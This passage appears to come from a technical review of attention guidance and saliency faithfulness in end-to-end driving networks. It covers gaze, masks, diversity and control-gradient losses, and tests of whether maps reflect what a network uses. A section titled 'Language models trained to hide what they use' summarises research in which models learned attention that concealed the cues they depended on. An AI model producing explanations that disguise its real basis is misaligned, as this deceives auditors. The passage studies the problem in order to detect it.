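The attention loss helped on four tasks but lowered success on the other two, from 42 to 20 per cent for towel folding. However, Zhou and colleagues kept the loss weight from an earlier method that used synthetic gaze, and a different weight might have worked better. On the bowl task, removing the crosshair only during the test reduced success from 72 to 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent for the attention loss. Much of the crosshair's advantage on that task therefore seems to come from the fresh cue in every frame.

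They also compared gaze with other crosshair positions on a task where the robot catches a rolling ball. Each version had 50 attempts.

| Crosshair position | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No crosshair | 14 |
| Random | 10 |
| Ball's current position | 12 |
| Ball's calculated future position | 38 |
| Predicted human gaze | 52 |

A segmentation mask resembles the crosshair on the ball's current position, and that crosshair brought no benefit. The operators looked where the ball would arrive, on average about 0.9 seconds before the robot's arm started to move, so gaze may help because it anticipates events. The 14-point gap between gaze and the calculated position is only about 1.4 standard errors, so a good forecast might work just as well. All the results come from one training run per network, on robot arms rather than cars.

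Drone racing results also suggest that attention guidance may not have to come from humans. In *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents* (2022), a controller trained with predicted pilot gaze handled unfamiliar flight paths better than one trained on raw images. So did a controller based on feature tracks, which follow distinctive points from frame to frame and need no gaze data.

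### FocusDrive: one chosen object per scene

FocusDrive (Liu, Ke and colleagues, September 2026) uses human judgement without an eye tracker. Software flagged NAVSIM training scenes with a collision risk, a traffic light or a need to give way, and proposed objects that might matter. A single annotator then picked one object per scene and marked its position. These labels cover 13.1 per cent of the training scenes. Vehicles make up 84 per cent of the chosen objects, traffic lights 7 per cent, stop signs 5 per cent and pedestrians 3 per cent, and there is no category for lane markings.

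The planner is a language model with two billion parameters that receives the front camera image. For a labelled scene, it learns to output four things in order: a short description of an object, a reference to one image patch, an action such as "slow down and go straight", and a path of eight points. The image is divided into 34 by 60 patches, each about 32 pixels across. To choose each output, the planner scores every word in its vocabulary and all 2,040 patches together. If it picks the patch that contains the described object, such as a lorry, that patch's features become its next input, so it can use them directly when generating the action and path. It can still attend to the rest of the image, and no loss penalises it for doing so.

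Liu and colleagues compared this with a planner that reasons only in text. The "warm-up" in the table is an earlier training stage in which the planner learns to describe and locate many objects per scene.

| Version | Warm-up | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning only | No | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Focus as text coordinates | No | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Focus as text coordinates | Yes | 88.3 | 88.5 |
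| Focus as a patch reference | No | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Patch's location without its features | Yes | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Focus as a patch reference | Yes | 88.9 | 89.1 |

Reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward then raised the text planner's scores to 90.2 PDMS and 90.1 EPDMS, and the full FocusDrive's scores to 91.1 on both metrics.

Writing the object's position as ordinary coordinates was enough for 0.8 of the 1.4 points gained on EPDMS. Those 0.8 points can't be credited entirely to the choice of object, because the text planner used a different reasoning format. A version that outputs the action without naming an object would have separated the two effects. The experiment also lacks a version in which software picks the nearest vehicle in each scene, so it does not show that human selection was necessary. The 13.1 per cent figure understates the labelling for the full version, because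 the warm-up used object labels from a broader set of scenes.

The annotations mostly concern braking, as the action in 89 per cent of the labelled scenes includes slowing down. The annotations were not designed to improve lane position, and FocusDrive's lane-keeping score fell from 97.8 to 97.1 during reinforcement learning. Its progress score also fell, from 86.7 to 84.9, but the car stayed on the drivable area in 98.8 per cent of scenes, up from 96.8 per cent.

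Liu and colleagues did not use recorded gaze to get this planning result. They trained a separate version to predict gaze maps, and its predictions correlated with recorded gaze at 0.64 in normal driving and 0.67 in safety-critical scenes. This shows that the patch method can locate what drivers look at, but not that recorded gaze would improve the planner.

### A loss that rewards variety

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's diversity loss rewards a network when its feature maps are active in different parts of the image, and it needs neither masks nor gaze data. They added it to TCP, a driving network that uses one front camera and predicts both a path and direct control commands.

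For each feature map *l*, softmax first converts the activations *m* into shares across the image. The method then multiplies these shares by the map's average activation, f̄, relative to that of the most active map:

$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

The loss takes the highest value at each position, adds these up, and puts a minus sign in front. Suppose the bend has four positions and the network has two equally active feature maps:

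| | Marking | Lorry | Trees | Sky | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Map 2, same place | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Map 2, on the lorry | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Map 2, on the sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.6 |

Each loss is for Map 1 paired with that version of Map 2. Moving Map 2 away from the marking lowers the loss, but the loss is the same whether it moves to the lorry or the sky. Only the driving loss can make the lorry the better choice. Scaling by average activation reduces the reward for barely active maps. If Map 2 were on the lorry but half as active as Map 1, the loss would be −1.25.

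Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also added the loss to an early version of TransFuser. They tested both networks on the LAV routes, a set of CARLA routes in two towns, and submitted TCP to the public CARLA leaderboard, which uses 100 secret routes. The ± values are standard deviations over five test runs of the same trained network.

| Test and network | Diversity loss | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction score |
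|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV, TCP | No | 53.10 ± 2.98 | 88.39 ± 3.14 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| | Yes | 61.87 ± 1.35 | 98.35 ± 1.67 | 0.63 ± 0.01 |
| LAV, TransFuser | No | 19.71 ± 0.79 | 48.09 ± 4.98 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
| | Yes | 29.60 ± 0.87 | 55.84 ± 6.80 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |
| Leaderboard, TCP | No | 58.56 | 83.14 | 0.69 |
| | Yes | 70.74 | 95.60 | 0.75 |

For TCP, roughly two-thirds of the gain in driving score came from completing more of each route and the rest from fewer or less serious infractions. The network with the diversity loss got stuck 0.10 times per kilometre on the leaderboard instead of 0.30.

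The LAV scores probably overstate the method's benefit, because Mirzaie and Rosenhahn chose the loss weight by its driving score on the same routes. The six weights they tried gave scores between 42.87 and 60.42, with no steady trend, and four of the six did worse than TCP without the loss. This irregularity suggests that scores vary widely by chance between training runs. The leaderboard result is better evidence because the routes were secret, but it still compares only two trained networks. Another group's reproduction of TCP scored 48 on the same leaderboard, so two reproductions of the same network differed by almost as much as the diversity loss raised the score.

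### Did interpretability reduce infractions?

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that their method makes the network more interpretable and that better interpretability goes with fewer infractions. To measure interpretability, they computed a saliency map from the last layer of the image encoder and turned it into a mask of highlighted pixels, S. They compared S with G, the pixels inside boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights:

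$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn use "saliency coverage" to mean precision, as defined in the formula above. The ranges below span four CARLA towns.

| Measure | TCP | TCP with diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of relevant objects | 0.06–0.09 | 0.27–0.33 |
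| Precision on relevant objects | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| IoU with relevant objects | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| IoU with the road | 0.01–0.02 | 0.30–0.41 |
| IoU with lane lines | 0.00 | 0.01–0.02 |

Coverage rose three- to fivefold while precision stayed about the same, which means the highlighted area grew. Coverage divided by precision gives the size of the highlighted area relative to the objects. In Town01 that ratio rose from about 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 to 0.30/0.02 = 15, though rounding makes these figures very approximate. A larger highlighted area covers more of everything, including the objects, and a map that highlighted the entire image would have perfect coverage.

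The increase for the road is harder to explain by size alone. If the highlighted area covered a random 30 per cent of the image and the road covered 35 per cent, their IoU would be about 0.19, well below the measured values. The network with the diversity loss therefore probably highlights the road more than chance would predict. The result for lane lines is uninformative because thin lines have a low IoU with any large area, and the study does not report how much of the lines the saliency map covered.

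The evidence for the link with infractions comes from just two networks, TCP with and without the diversity loss, because the study reports no overlap measures for TransFuser. Two networks are too few to establish a correlation, since a straight line fits any two points. The diversity loss may have improved driving as a general regulariser, with the larger highlighted area only a side effect. Measuring coverage for all six loss weights would have been a much better test, because their driving scores differed widely.

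The changes in individual infractions only partly fit the claim. On the leaderboard, collisions with fixed objects fell from 0.28 to 0.06 per kilometre and red-light violations from 0.09 to 0.05. But collisions with vehicles rose from 0.11 to 0.14, although the network's saliency map covered more of each vehicle in all four towns. Stop-sign violations on the LAV routes also rose, from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this rise to speed, because the original TCP drove hesitantly and so met the simulator's stopping rule by accident. If they are right, infractions can change for reasons unrelated to what the network highlights.

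They also correlated the total amount of saliency with the steering command. In the control branch, the correlation was +0.122 with the diversity loss and −0.223 without it, and they take the positive sign as evidence of attention to relevant cues. However, the sign shows only whether saliency tends to be greater when the car steers right or left. The strength of the link depends on the squared correlations, 0.015 and 0.050, so it was stronger in the original TCP, without the diversity loss, although they claim the opposite. In the path branch, the link was stronger with the diversity loss (+0.186 against −0.060).

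### Attention trained on control gradients

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention*, take the target for attention from the driving network itself. Their parking network combines six camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature grid, as UniAD does. An attention map A then multiplies the features in each cell. An extra loss trains A to match the gradient of the control output with respect to the features *f*, which measures how much the steering, throttle and brake would change if those features changed slightly:

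$$L_C = \left\lVert A - \frac{\partial\,\text{control}}{\partial f}\right\rVert_1$$

This differs from the gradient that normally trains a network, which comes from the error. Suppose the network steers by −0.20 × (0.25 $h_1$ + 0.75 $h_2$), where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are again the curves of the lane marking and the lorry's side, and both equal 1. The network predicts −0.20, the same as the human's steering, so the error gradient is zero. The control gradient still has a size of 0.05 for the marking and 0.15 for the lorry, so it provides a target even on frames the network already gets right.

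The same example shows the method's weakness. The target is three times as large for the lorry because the network already relies on it more. A control gradient may therefore reinforce a mistaken reliance that a lane mask can correct.

In CARLA, the network had to park in slots that were not in its training data. Chen and colleagues tested the attention method alongside an explicit code for the target slot's position and a side task of predicting the car's path.

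| Other additions | Success without control-aided attention (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot position | 74.0 ± 5.7 | 81.1 ± 4.5 |
| Path prediction | 76.0 ± 6.0 | 80.2 ± 4.9 |
| Both | 81.0 ± 5.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 |

CBAM, an attention module that learns without a target for where to attend, reached 82.4 per cent with both additions. The extra attention layers therefore account for little of the gain, most of which probably comes from the control-gradient target. Each difference is not much larger than the variation in the results, but all three are in the same direction.

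The network as a whole was still trained with labels, since it also learned segmentation and depth and copied a planner that had access to the simulator's true segmentation. These labels may have helped it learn features for which the control gradient was a useful guide. The car park also had no moving vehicles or pedestrians, so misleading cues like the lorry were probably rarer than on a road.

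### What a fair comparison would need

Each guide has its own network and its own measure of success:

| Guide | Network | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane mask | PilotNet | Squared steering error (lower is better) | 0.396 | 0.333 |
| Mask of six classes | CIL++, 14 hours of data | Success in CARLA (%) | 41 | 79 |
| One chosen object | FocusDrive, before reinforcement learning | EPDMS | 87.7 | 89.1 |
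| Diversity loss | TCP | CARLA leaderboard driving score | 58.56 | 70.74 |
| Control gradient | Parking network | Parking success (%) | 81.0 | 87.5 |

These results suggest that a network can improve without supervision on which regions matter, but they aren't enough to rank the types of guidance. The attention loss in CIL++ has the largest gain in success rate, but it was added to an unusually weak network, and a 1.4-point gain may be harder to achieve for a planner near the top of its benchmark.

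No published study appears to test masks, gaze, the diversity loss and control gradients on the same network. *Visual Attention for Behavioral Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (2018) came closer than most by developing two attention maps for a driving network, one learned from gaze and one without it. CIL++ would suit a fuller comparison because a gaze map could replace the mask in its attention loss, as Porres and colleagues suggested, and because it trains in Town01, where Makrigiorgos and colleagues recorded their gaze data. The comparison should also include an average mask as a control, which Robinet's experiment lacked.

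## Does attention on the lane show that the network uses the lane?

A saliency map from an unguided network is at least independent evidence, because training didn't reward the network for where the map fell. Once the map is part of the loss, training can lower that loss either by making the network steer by the lane or by changing only the activations or attention weights that produce the map, while the network keeps steering by the lorry. A well-placed map doesn't show which of these happened.

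An attention map is faithful if changing the pixels it highlights changes the network's output and changing the other pixels doesn't. To test this, an engineer has to alter pixels and measure the effect on the driving.

### A near-perfect heatmap with the same steering

Bojarski and colleagues use VisualBackProp to compute a heatmap from PilotNet's convolutional layers only. The fully connected layers that follow can give the lane features any weight, including zero.

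Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map for the marking, with activation *m*, and one for the lorry, with activation *l*. The later layers compute

$$\hat y = -(w_m\,m + w_l\,l)$$

At first $w_m$ is zero, so the network steers entirely by the lorry. Training then divides *l* by 100 and multiplies $w_l$ by 100:

| | *m* | *l* | $w_l$ | D | Steering | Steering without the marking | Steering without the lorry |
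|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| After | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The distraction loss almost disappears, but the network steers exactly as before on every image. A feature map with small activations adds little to the heatmap, no matter how heavily the later layers weight it.

VisualBackProp multiplies the averages of all five convolutional layers, so small changes in each layer can have a large combined effect without a weight as large as 20. Such a weight is unusual, and many training procedures penalise large weights. In one of Robinet's example frames, D fell from 0.92 to 0.49, so the heat off the marking fell about twelvefold relative to the heat on it. Dimming the off-lane features by a factor of 1.64 in each layer would produce this drop, since 1.64⁵ is about 12. This assumes that every layer has separate features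 for the lane and for other objects, which is doubtful in the early layers.

Robinet's networks did more than rescale their activations, because their steering improved, but regularisation alone could explain that improvement.

### Zero attention loss without using the marking

The attention loss covers only the last transformer layer of CIL++, and by then the tokens have already exchanged information. Suppose a lane-only mask puts the whole target on the lane marking's token, and the network's attention matches it exactly. The attention loss is then zero, but if that token also carries information about the curve of the lorry's side, the network can still steer by the lorry.

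Averaging over the four heads can also hide whether the network uses the lane. In the earlier example, the target was 0.25 for the marking and 0.75 for the lorry. The average would match this target exactly if one head attended only to the marking and the other three only to the lorry. But if the later layers don't use the first head's output, this layer's attention to the marking has no effect on the steering.

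### Language models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced this kind of mismatch on purpose. They chose words that a language model needed for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

Here *a* is the total attention on the chosen words. In one task, the model had to identify the gender of the person in a short biography, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. The results below use λ = 0.1.

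| Model | Accuracy without pronouns (%) | Accuracy, no penalty (%) | Attention on pronouns, no penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Attention on pronouns with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention model | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 3.4 |
| Recurrent network | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| BERT, a transformer | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | below 0.001 |

The penalised models must still have used the pronouns, because they could not have been so accurate without them. The recurrent network had passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set its attention on the pronouns to zero, it still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly. The simple model could not pass information between words, so it enlarged the pronouns' internal vectors to make up for their small attention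 weights, the same rescaling as in the lorry example.

In another task, the penalty did remove the dependence. The simple model had to judge whether film reviews were positive, with an irrelevant sentence added to each. At λ = 1, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 per cent, about the same as without the review. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to satisfy the penalty while keeping its accuracy.

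These experiments show that a network's attention can differ from what it uses, but they don't measure how often this happens in driving. The penalty applied to attention on words that the model needed, so training strongly favored using those words without visibly attending to them. A lane mask directs attention to something that helps with steering, so using the lane may be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

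Researchers had already debated whether attention explains a model's output. According to Pruthi and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found other attention weights that gave the same predictions and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues object that the model would never have produced those weights itself. Serrano and Smith set a trained model's highest attention weights to zero and often had to remove many before the prediction changed. One could test CIL++ the same way, by zeroing its attention on the lane tokens and measuring how much the steering changes.

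### Checking maps against a randomised network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learnt. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps. Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, gave the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. With Integrated Gradients, which Mehraban and colleagues used on Australian highways, the signs of the values soon lost any relation to the original map, but the outline of the object stayed visible.

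VisualBackProp is bound to fail the first steps of this check, because randomising PilotNet's fully connected layers would scramble the steering but leave the heatmap unchanged. Its resemblance to layer-wise relevance propagation also supports it less than it seemed to. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network.

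Other methods do better on the randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier, whose maps changed greatly once all the blocks were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. But a map that passes may still be unfaithful, because the check doesn't measure whether the output depends on the highlighted pixels.

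Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, a check that would suit attention guidance well. An engineer could shuffle the steering angles among the frames but keep each frame's own lane mask. The distraction loss would still push the heatmap onto the markings, although the angles would no longer be related to the lane. If the heatmaps looked as good as those of a normally trained guided network, they would be poor evidence of how either network steers.

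### Masking what the network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested attention by altering the image. Their steering network learns an attention weight for each of 200 positions in the image, without a mask or gaze data as a target. They checked its attention as follows:

1. Scatter 500 points over the attention map, with more points where attention is high.
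2. Group neighbouring points into blobs and draw an outline around each blob.
3. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
4. Keep the blob if the prediction gets worse, and discard it if not.

They discarded 62 per cent of the blobs on one set of recordings and 58 per cent on another. The paper's introduction describes step 3 differently, as setting attention weights to zero. The difference matters because the features at one position can include information from surrounding pixels, and that information remains in the image if only the weights change.

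The percentages count blobs, so they don't show how much of the attention was spurious. Masking one blob at a time can miss cues that substitute for each other. If the network can steer by either lane line, removing only one changes little, so the method would discard both, even though the network needs at least one of them. A black patch may also disturb the steering just because the training images contained nothing like it.

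Other driving studies treat the attention weights as the explanation. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to weight 48 overlapping image regions and presents the weights as showing which parts of the image matter most. But the smallest regions each cover an eighth of the image, so even weights that accurately reflected what the network used could not single out a lane line.

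In *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020), Waymo researchers tried to make attention faithful by design. The part of the network that plans the path receives the attended features only as a short summary, but it receives information about the road and its lanes separately. When Kim and Bansal sent this information through the summary as well, either the attention became diffuse or the driving got worse. The attention map can therefore help explain how the network reacts to other vehicles, but not whether it uses the lane. The design also needs an overhead drawing with lanes and vehicles in separate channels, and Kim and Bansal consider this separation infeasible for a network that takes in camera images directly.

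### Evidence that guidance can change what a network uses

The Energy loss that Rao and colleagues used on photographs is harder to satisfy by rescaling. Several of their saliency methods measure each feature's contribution to the output, so they take the later layers into account. In the rescaling example, multiplying each activation by its weight gives a contribution of 0 for the marking and 0.20 for the lorry, before and after rescaling. Because all of the contribution stays on the lorry, the loss doesn't improve until the steering changes.

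Rao and colleagues also measured reliance without a map, in an experiment with birds on misleading backgrounds. They trained one set of networks to classify the bird and another to classify the background, and guided each set towards what it had to classify. Only 1 per cent of the training images had bounding boxes, and each figure is an average over four runs.

| Task | Accuracy on waterbirds on land, unguided (%) | With Energy loss (%) | Overall accuracy, unguided (%) | With Energy loss (%) |
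|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the bird | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Classify the background | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 80.1 | 83.6 |

Accuracy rose in both tasks, which is good evidence that guidance changed what the networks used. It did not end their reliance on the misleading cue, since the guided networks classified only 56 per cent of the waterbirds on land correctly and guessing would get half. These results also come from B-cos networks, which, unlike PilotNet and CIL++, are designed so that their explanations match their computations.

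### When the map is right about a wrong cause

A saliency map may also be faithful while the network relies on the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a network can learn to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light never comes on before it brakes. A faithful saliency map would highlight the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses this as its classic example and treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light.

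Recorded driving can hide this kind of error. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that trained the same network with and without a record of the car's own past positions:

| Network | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without | 0.989 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

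The extra information improved predictions on recordings but roughly doubled interventions and collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same combination of low open-loop error and poor closed-loop performance as typical of causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network with a switch for each factor in its input:

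$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

*X* is the list of factors, and *G* is a list of ones and zeros that turns them on or off. The network trains with random settings of *G*. The researchers then let it drive with different settings, or ask an expert what to do in situations where different settings lead to different actions, and keep the best setting. With the lane marking and the lorry as the two factors, there are four settings. "Marking only" and "lorry only" fit the recorded bend equally well, but the car stays in its lane when the lorry drifts only under "marking only".

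A lane mask represents an engineer's assumption about what the human driver was steering by. A penalty on the attention map doesn't prevent the network from using other factors, so the engineer still has to test what the network steers by.

### Suppressing features inside a planner

In July 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard published an intervention study of GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. Their sparse autoencoder represents the activations just before the scoring step with 256 features, of which at most 64 are active at once. To measure a feature's influence, they replace its activation with its average over the dataset and record how much each predicted score changes.

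One feature that responds to a car close ahead also influences the predicted traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learnt that a close car in front often means a junction or a red light. This shortcut is plausible, and a saliency map highlighting the car would not have revealed its effect on the traffic-light score.

They then set three features to zero in every scene. One had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The figures below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

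| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 49.6 | 59.3 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 74.6 | 87.5 |
| No at-fault collision | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Time to collision | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Driving direction | 89.4 | 96.5 |
| Traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 63.8 | 53.8 |

The planner's choices clearly depended on these features, but whether the features represented a mistake is less clear. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features stand for. They also describe no separate data for choosing them, so the gain may be smaller on new scenes. The planner also became more cautious, which alone could explain why it collided and left the road less often.

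Suppressing the three features raised EPDMS by 9.7 points, but adding the autoencoder had first lowered it from 52.4 to 49.6, so the net gain over the original planner is 6.9 points. Even this may overstate the benefit of removing those particular features. With a larger autoencoder and nothing suppressed, the planner scored 55.2, which is 2.8 points above the original, so small errors in reconstructing the activations can also raise the score. Suppressing three randomly chosen features would have been a useful control.

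The published suppression results don't cover the group of features for intersections and lane markings. Suppressing that group and measuring lane keeping would test directly whether GTRS uses the markings.

### Moving the paint

For a guided network, a direct test is to edit the lane markings in held-out images and compare the change in steering with that of an unguided network trained on the same recordings. The edits should include some that ought to have no effect:

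| Edit | Expected response if the network steers by the markings |
|---|---|
| Move both lines 30 cm to the left | Steers further left |
| Repaint the lines fainter, or yellow instead of white | Hardly changes |
| Erase the lines and fill the gaps with asphalt | Changes, unless another cue shows the lane |
| Alter an equally large strip of plain road | Hardly changes |
| Move the lorry slightly within its own lane | Hardly changes |

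Moving the lines is the most informative edit because the correct response is known. A small response to removing the lines is hard to interpret, because a good network may use the edge of the road instead. The shift must follow the road's perspective. In one of the CIL++ cameras, 30 centimetres is about eight pixels at a distance of ten metres but fewer than three at 30 metres.

The comparison with the unguided network matters because that network may already use the markings. These invented figures show the average change in steering for three possible results:

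| Network | Lines moved | Lorry moved | Plain road altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Guided, relies more on the lane | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Guided, only the map improved | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Guided, more sensitive to everything | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The final network would look like a success without the last two columns. Each row should average several training runs, and the lorry edits need frames with a vehicle nearby.

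Running the same experiment on Robinet's 80 networks could test whether D measures reliance on the lane. If it does, the networks with a lower D should respond more to moved lines and less to a moved lorry.

Kim and Canny's masking and NVIDIA's 2017 shift experiment are useful precedents, but both used unguided networks and altered whatever the map highlighted, not just the paint. The test could run in closed loop for CIL++, because an engineer can change the road surface in CARLA and all three cameras will then show the same moved lines. A car that steers by the markings should settle about 30 centimetres to the left of its usual path.

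## Does guidance make the predictions more reliable?

A network that steers by the lane markings can still be unreliable, because it may steer by them badly or fail when they disappear. An engineer can measure reliability as five separate properties:

- average error, on recordings or in closed loop
- spread between networks trained in the same way
- behaviour in new weather or new towns
- rare but severe failures
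- warning when the output is wrong

A method can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, if every network trained with it makes the same mistake in fog, the spread between networks is small, but the networks are still unsafe.

The table shows what each study measured. The study in the last row, *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, used segmentation as an input. Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) replaced the camera image with a predicted segmentation and trained a CARLA driving network on that alone.

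| Study | Average error or score | Spread between training runs | New conditions | Severe failures | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinet, distraction loss | Recorded frames | Yes, 20 runs | New stretches of similar motorway | No | No |
| Porres and colleagues, attention loss | Simulated drives | No | New town and weather | Infraction score | No |
| Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, diversity loss | Simulated drives | No | Secret routes | Infractions per kilometre | No |
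| ViRA, foundation model | Recorded scenes, some simulated drives | No | A second benchmark | Collisions, leaving the road | No |
| Ishihara and colleagues, multi-task training | Simulated drives | Yes, 3 runs | New town | Red lights crossed | No |
| Behl and colleagues, segmentation as input | Simulated drives | Yes | New town and weather | Collisions | No |

None of these studies tested a warning. Only Ishihara et al. and Behl et al. measured everything else, and neither group guided the network's attention towards a mask.

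### Why a lower steering error may not mean better driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, 2018) trained 45 steering networks in CARLA and compared their errors on recordings with how often the networks reached their destination. The networks differed in several ways, including depth, loss function and amount of training data. Two of them had the same squared steering error of 0.0066 in the test town, but one completed 4 per cent of its drives there and the other 56 per cent.

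An average error doesn't depend on when the errors occur or whether they cancel out. These invented error patterns all have the same squared error over 100 frames:

| Steering errors | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1° and −1° in turn | 1 | 1 | Slight weaving |
| +1° in every frame | 1 | 1 | Steady drift to one side |
| 5° in four frames at the start of a bend, otherwise zero | 1 | 0.2 | Late turn |

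Codevilla and colleagues found a real case like the late turn. Two networks predicted the recorded steering about equally well, but one completed most of its drives while the other crashed in every drive, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

They also tested which offline measures best predict driving success. The correlations below are absolute values and cover the better half of the networks, driving in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

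| Offline measure | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with disturbances added to the recorded driving | 0.54 |
| Squared error, front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Left, straight or right classification error, front camera | 0.65 |

Side cameras and disturbances show the road from positions and angles that are rare in good driving, so the error partly measures how well the network would recover from a mistake. Robinet recorded with only a front camera. His best measure by this ranking, classification error, accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in success (0.65²).

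Later work suggests that even this is optimistic for difficult traffic. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 versions of TransFuser on the long, busy Longest6 routes in CARLA. Classification error correlated only weakly with driving score (0.22). Many of the versions were the same network at different stages of training or with some units switched off, so the 82 results are not independent.

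Aich and colleagues got a higher correlation, 0.69, by giving more weight to errors in frames where the network was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. Estimating it with several networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. They tuned how the measure combines different errors, which may have made the correlation higher than it would be on new networks.

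The distraction loss lowered the average of all three steering errors that Robinet measured. Given these correlations, the reduction is encouraging, but it doesn't show that his guided networks would stay in their lane more often.

### Repeated drives and repeated training

Porres and colleagues repeated only the test drives, not the training, and so did Mirzaie and Rosenhahn. The simulator's seed determines where other cars and pedestrians appear, but the network's initial weights and the order of its training frames depend on a separate training seed. Repeated drives therefore don't show how another network trained in the same way would drive.

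Suppose training luck changes a network's true success rate with a standard deviation of σ_t, and luck in the test drives adds a standard deviation of σ_d. The average over *m* test runs of one network then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{m}}$$

If σ_t is 10 percentage points and σ_d is 8, the standard error for a single trained network is 11.0 points after three test runs and 10.0 after a hundred. More test runs cannot bring it below 10. With only one network, the researchers can see only the spread between test runs, and three runs would suggest a standard error of 8/√3 = 4.6 points. Training three networks and testing each once would reduce the true standard error to 7.4 points and let the researchers measure the spread between networks.

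A network's driving performance can vary widely by chance between training runs. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained CILRS 12 times and found that its success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42 per cent. Starting from an encoder pre-trained on photographs reduced this only to 38 per cent. Newer planners may vary less. In *MOVER* (2026), three training runs of a planner called ResWorld had driving scores between 87.41 and 89.52, each measured over 220 CARLA routes.

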